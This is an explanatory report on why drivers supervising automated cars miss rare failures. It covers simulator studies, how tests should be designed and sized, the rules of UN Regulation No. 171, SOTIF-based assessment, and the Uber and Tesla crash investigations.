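Drivers might also stay alert if the automation did a little less for them. *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) describes an experiment in which 48 people drove through a simulated suburb with automatic emergency braking. The system missed some hazards, worked perfectly or raised false alarms. Drivers watched more closely when the braking was less sensitive, and they coped better with a potentially fatal failure. Giving the car more control made drivers perform worse whatever the sensitivity. (The paper describes the cars as Level 3, but the drivers had to monitor them, which makes their task closer to Level 2.)

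Drivers of the less sensitive system may have performed better because they watched more closely. But they may also have had practice with missed hazards, which would have prepared them for another failure to brake. The experiment therefore doesn't show that they would have coped better with a different kind of failure, such as a steering error.

Manufacturers wouldn't necessarily be right to make braking less sensitive, even if the whole benefit came from vigilance. A car that misses twice as many hazards is safer only if its drivers overlook less than half as large a share of those misses. The fall from 80% to 18% in the spacecraft task would have been more than enough, but it applied only to the first miss. By the second, the unpractised students did nearly as well as the practised ones, so from then on a less sensitive system would mostly have given everyone more misses to deal with.

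The argument is stronger where high sensitivity produces many false alarms. Lowering the sensitivity would reduce them, making the braking less annoying and each warning more believable, and might add few misses. The best balance depends on how many misses a given reduction in false alarms adds, which will differ between braking systems.

### Doing without the driver in rare failures

A manufacturer could instead build a car that doesn't need a quick response from the driver when something rare goes wrong. The driver could still take over on request, but if nobody responded, the car would have to reach a safe state by itself.

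In the German simulator experiments, the malfunctioning car signalled, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. A real car that detected a fault in its steering, brakes, power supply or main sensors could do that only if it had a working backup for the failed part. It might also have to keep driving for several minutes with reduced abilities, because not every road has a safe place to stop and stopping in a motorway lane could be more dangerous than the original fault.

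Catching a silent failure takes a separate system, because the part that failed gives no sign of it. The second system would have to monitor the road by other means and brake when the main one did not. Suppose that each system overlooks one hazard in 100. If their errors were independent, both would overlook the same hazard about once in 10,000. But if a tenth of each system's errors came from conditions that defeat them both, such as dense fog, they would fail together about once in 1,000. The value of a second system therefore depends mostly on how differently it works from the first.

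The second system would also sometimes brake when nothing is in the way, and engineers would have to choose its sensitivity. That choice is a little simpler when the car doesn't depend on a vigilant driver, because engineers no longer have to consider whether fewer misses will make the driver careless, though unneeded braking would still endanger following traffic.

Restricting where and how fast the car drives itself makes all of this easier. With half a second of delay and firm braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 93 metres to stop from 110 km/h and 23 metres from 50 km/h. If its sensors can reliably detect a stationary object only up to 40 metres away, it can stop in time in town but not on the motorway. A manufacturer that imposed such limits would have to sell a system that switches off in heavy rain, refuses many roads or drives more slowly than its owner would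 like. It would also need a much better estimate of how often the remaining failures occur, because no attentive driver would be there to catch them.

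## Testing and approving systems with rare failures

Manufacturers have to show that a car is safe before anyone has owned it for long. This is difficult when failures are rare, because testers see few of them and the drivers in a test haven't used the car long enough to behave like owners.

### What a test should record

A finding that one driver in ten missed a failure means little unless readers know what the drivers had experienced beforehand. Researchers should record how long each driver had used the automation without a failure, when in the session the failure came and what kind it was. They should also record whether it was the driver's first failure, how long it came after any previous one, and whether training or a warning had prepared the driver for it.

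Recent experiments differ widely on these points.

| Study | Automated driving before the first test failure | Failures per driver in the test | Preparation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victor and colleagues | 30 minutes | 1 | Told that the system had limits |
| Nkusi and colleagues, group without limits | About 2 hours over two weeks | 1 | Told to monitor the system |
| Correa-Jullian and colleagues | Practice, then 2 to 4 minutes | 4 | Practised a takeover request |
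| George and colleagues | Practice, then less than 2 minutes | 8 | Told that detection errors could cause collisions |

*The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the third of these experiments, which analysed 50 people who each took four five-minute drives in a simulated Level 3 car. The car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely in every drive, but gave a warning in only two of the four. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth experiment, which compared two ways of sharing the steering between driver and car. It had 24 drivers, and in all eight of each driver's automated drives, the car steered towards a motorcycle without warning.

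Both designs suit the researchers' questions. Each driver tries every version of the system, so differences between people matter less. But neither design can show how an unprepared driver would respond to a first failure after long reliable use.

### Averages that hide the first response

Suppose that 40% of drivers miss their first failure and 5% miss each later one. If every driver meets eight failures, the average miss rate is

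(40% + 7 × 5%) / 8 = 9.4%

With 20 failures per driver, the average would fall to 6.8%, even though drivers would respond no better to the first failure. For an owner whose car fails once in many months, the rate may be closer to the 40%.

Varying the order of the drives spreads the first failures evenly over the versions being compared, which makes the comparison fair, but each version's average still mixes first failures with later ones. Researchers can avoid this by reporting first failures separately, but this leaves a much smaller sample. In the experiment by Correa-Jullian and colleagues, only about 25 of the 50 drivers would have met their first test failure without a warning.

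### Separating position, order and gap

A fixed session length causes less trouble if researchers measure how drivers respond at the moment of a failure, because later events can't affect that response. The time left after the last failure can then vary between sessions.

In the following design, every driver supervises a car for 60 minutes and meets three hazards that the car silently fails to handle. The researchers measure how the driver responds to the third failure. The car also handles four similar hazards correctly. For some drivers these come between the second and third failures, and for the others they come after the third. Every driver therefore experiences the same failure rate per hour and per hazard.

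| Group | Failures at minute | Gap before the third failure | Hazards handled correctly in that gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5, 10, 15 | 5 minutes | 0 |
| B | 35, 40, 45 | 5 minutes | 0 |
| C | 5, 10, 30 | 20 minutes | 0 |
| D | 20, 25, 45 | 20 minutes | 0 |
| E | 20, 25, 45 | 20 minutes | 4 |

A and B have the same gaps between failures but differ in the failures' position. D and E differ only in order. Their failures come at the same minutes, but E's drivers see four successes before the third failure.

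Testing the effect of the gap takes two comparisons, because the drivers in each also differ in another way. A and C have the same history up to minute 10, but C's drivers have been watching for 15 minutes longer when the third failure comes. B and D have the third failure at the same minute, but B's drivers went longer before their first failure. If both comparisons gave the same result, the gap would be the likely reason.

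Comparing the first failures, at minutes 5, 20 and 35, also shows how failure-free time affects drivers who haven't yet seen the car fail. In this design, the effect of a failure's position still includes the effect of tiredness, so it would help to add a group that follows B's schedule but rests shortly before minute 35.

An hour in a simulator can't reproduce months of ownership. Researchers could better capture that experience by recruiting people who already own the car, reading their failure history from its logs and testing them on a track. Owners choose how much to use the automation, so their exposure to failures wouldn't be randomised, but the study would include failure histories too long to create in a laboratory session.

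### How many drivers a test needs

Each driver has only one first failure, so estimating the crash rate more precisely requires more drivers. On Victor and colleagues' test track, 21 of 76 drivers crashed, a rate of 28% with a 95% interval from about 19% to 39%. This estimate is precise enough to show a serious problem, but not to tell whether a redesign has reduced the rate by a quarter.

Showing that misses are rare takes many more people. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that n drivers all respond in time is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, this chance must be no more than 5% when p is 0.01:

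0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

About 300 drivers would therefore have to face a first failure, and all of them would have to respond in time. If one missed it, the test would need about 475 drivers to support the same claim. A good system could also easily fail such a test, because with a true miss rate of 0.5%, the chance that all 300 drivers respond in time is only 22%.

Comparing schedules also takes many drivers. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 20% and 40% requires about 82 drivers per group, or 410 for the five groups above. Measuring reaction times instead would take fewer drivers, but a slightly slower reaction may not matter unless it leads to a crash.

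The total testing time depends even more on how long each driver uses the system before it fails. Testing 300 drivers takes 150 hours if each drives for 30 minutes before the failure, and 30,000 hours if each drives for 100 hours.

Testers also need to know how often the car itself fails. If failures occur at random, testers need about 30,000 failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours. A software update halfway through could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

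### What UN Regulation No. 171 requires

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets approval rules for Level 2 systems. In the introduction, UNECE warns that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and to supervise it less over time.

The regulation deals with this mainly through driver monitoring. Above 10 km/h, the original version allows the following delays at most.

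| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then | Distance covered at 110 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look at the road | 153 metres |
| 8 seconds | Repeated the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 244 metres |
| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take control | 397 metres |
| 18 seconds | Begun to bring itself to a safe stop | 550 metres |

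Under the UNECE regulation, a driver who looks back at the road for as little as 200 milliseconds can count as attentive again. If that were the only rule, a driver could look away almost all the time. The regulation therefore also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away, but its general requirements don't specify how many are too many.

Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, limits the cumulative time a driver can look away, though its ratings are not a condition of approval. According to Nkusi and colleagues, its 2025 protocol sets the limit at ten seconds within any 30 seconds, and a driver who gets a warning for this has to look back at the road for two seconds.

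None of these limits would have caught the drivers on the test track who watched the object and waited for the car to brake. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems can't directly detect this kind of mental disengagement.

The UNECE regulation also requires manufacturers to guard against overreliance, but they demonstrate this by meeting its rules on driver information, monitoring and warnings. Drivers must also be able to control the effects of a system failure, allowing for their "potential reaction time". The regulation doesn't specify whether this is the reaction time of a driver in the first hour of use or of one who has seen no failure for a year. The general requirements don't call for testing drivers after the system has worked reliably for a long time.

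Nkusi and colleagues argue that approval tests should include repeated use and account for which events drivers have already experienced. Some drivers in their study crashed even though the simulated car enforced both the five-second rule and the Euro NCAP limit.

### Which version applies in late 2026

The original regulation took effect on 22 September 2024 and requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Governments have since adopted a first series of amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the amendments cover systems that start manoeuvres themselves and systems that can skip requests for drivers to put their hands on the wheel.

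A second series of amendments would extend manoeuvres started by the car to roads other than motorways and strengthen driver monitoring. The UN working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January and sent it for a June vote, according to the meeting record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). Countries then have six months to object, a period mentioned in a United Nations notice (2025) about an earlier change to the same regulation. Even if the June vote succeeded, the second series could not have been in force in October 2026, so the first series is the newest that can apply. The gaze limits may still change, since GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposed supplement to the first series that revises the criteria for visual engagement.

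At the January meeting, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. The working party's chair said it would welcome safety data from any country. The exchange suggests that regulators were extending the rules without much evidence of how drivers had behaved under them, though it doesn't show that the earlier versions were unsafe.

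### Scenarios and the Dutch proposal

The international standard ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers dangers that arise when nothing in the car has broken, such as a camera that can't detect an object in heavy fog. Engineers list scenarios, look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and try to reduce the risk from known and unknown scenarios to an acceptable level.

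The standard treats driver inattention as foreseeable misuse that makes a dangerous situation harder to control. A scenario could therefore account for failure timing, for example by specifying a stationary object in fog and a driver who has had 200 hours without a failure. Engineers would then need an estimate of how such a driver responds, which the experiments so far can't provide.

The Dutch government is considering whether to add human factors to vehicle approval, and it asked the research organisation TNO whether the SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) approach could help. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for assessing human-machine interfaces (HMIs) for mode confusion, in which a driver misunderstands what the automation is doing. An assessor uses the owner's manual to map every change between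 driving modes, lists how each message or control input could go wrong, and tests the doubtful cases in the car.

Researchers tested a BMW with both Level 2 and Level 3 automation on German roads. Once, the Level 3 system switched on in slow traffic and issued a takeover request seconds later, as the traffic pulled away. The driver pressed the accelerator hard, but the car did not respond because he was touching the steering wheel too lightly. The car's behaviour followed the UN rule for such systems. Other drivers coped with takeover requests when they had no urgent need to accelerate, so the problem depended on when the request came.

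On another drive, the car displayed a message that its Level 3 mode was ending soon, without showing how soon. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that drivers who have seen this message many times may no longer treat it as urgent. They couldn't test this because the driver was seeing the message for the first time.

They also recognise that an assessor's own experience can bias the result. An expert who knows the system's weaknesses is a poor substitute for an owner who has used it without trouble for a year. They suggest the authority could instead ask the manufacturer to prove that each suspected problem does not occur. Their method identifies possible problems but doesn't estimate how often these would cause harm, and they leave open how an assessor could find every triggering condition.

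### Safety drivers on public roads

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads often pay safety drivers to watch for failures. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The safety driver had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

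The NTSB described the safety driver's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and also criticised Uber's oversight. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and it rarely reviewed the recordings of its safety drivers.

Safety drivers watch for hours, and their task becomes more monotonous as the software improves. Paying them doesn't remove that problem, but an employer can shorten shifts, put a second person in the car and check the video. A manufacturer can't easily do any of these for its customers.

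Companies that test self-driving cars commonly report how often safety drivers intervene, but this number can fall simply because the drivers miss more failures. Suppose a car fails 100 times in each of two months. If its safety drivers catch 95 failures in the first month but become less attentive and catch 70 in the second, interventions fall by about a quarter although the car is no better. Most missed failures may cause no harm, so nobody notices them. The company could find some of them by replaying the sensor recordings, then check whether each driver misses more failures as the time since their last intervention grows.

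### Failures that return at the same place

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, left its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier between the motorway and an exit lane, killing the driver. The NTSB attributed the crash to the system's limitations, the driver's overreliance on it and his distraction, probably by a phone game.

The driver had told people close to him that the car had steered towards that barrier before, and data from the car showed at least one earlier correction there. So he knew about this kind of failure and where to expect it. The crash shows that such experience doesn't always protect people, though a single case can't show how often it does. If the car had passed the spot without trouble on other days, that might have reassured him.

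This risk was concentrated in a few seconds of his route, so an average failure rate per hour would describe it poorly. Testers should record where each failure happens and drive through that place repeatedly, in different light and traffic.

More recent reports also suggest that many drivers can meet the same failure at one place, each perhaps for the first time. In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas equipped with the supervised system sold as Full Self-Driving, after reports that cars had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. Several cars reportedly had trouble at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. Opening an investigation is not a finding that the system is defective.

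### What crash records leave out

NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. This shows whether the automation may have been involved, but not how recently the driver had seen it fail.

Crash records also omit the failures that drivers caught. UN Regulation No. 171 relies partly on manufacturers to monitor their cars in use, but it defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision in which someone needs medical help or a safety device such as an airbag deploys. This definition excludes a failure that the driver corrects by steering back from a lane marking, though that correction may affect how the driver responds to the next failure.

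Without data on the failures that drivers corrected, a pattern in the crashes is easy to misread. In the earlier example of a car that fails at random, on average once per 100 hours, half of all failures come more than 69 hours after the previous one. Half of the crashes would therefore follow a gap of more than 69 hours even if the gap had no effect on drivers.

Manufacturers could make a better comparison using logs from connected cars. For each crash that followed a silent failure, they could record how many hours of automated driving had passed since the driver last corrected the car, then do the same for a random sample of failures that drivers caught. If long gaps were more common before the crashes than before the caught failures, in similar places and conditions, that would be evidence that long gaps make drivers slower to step in.
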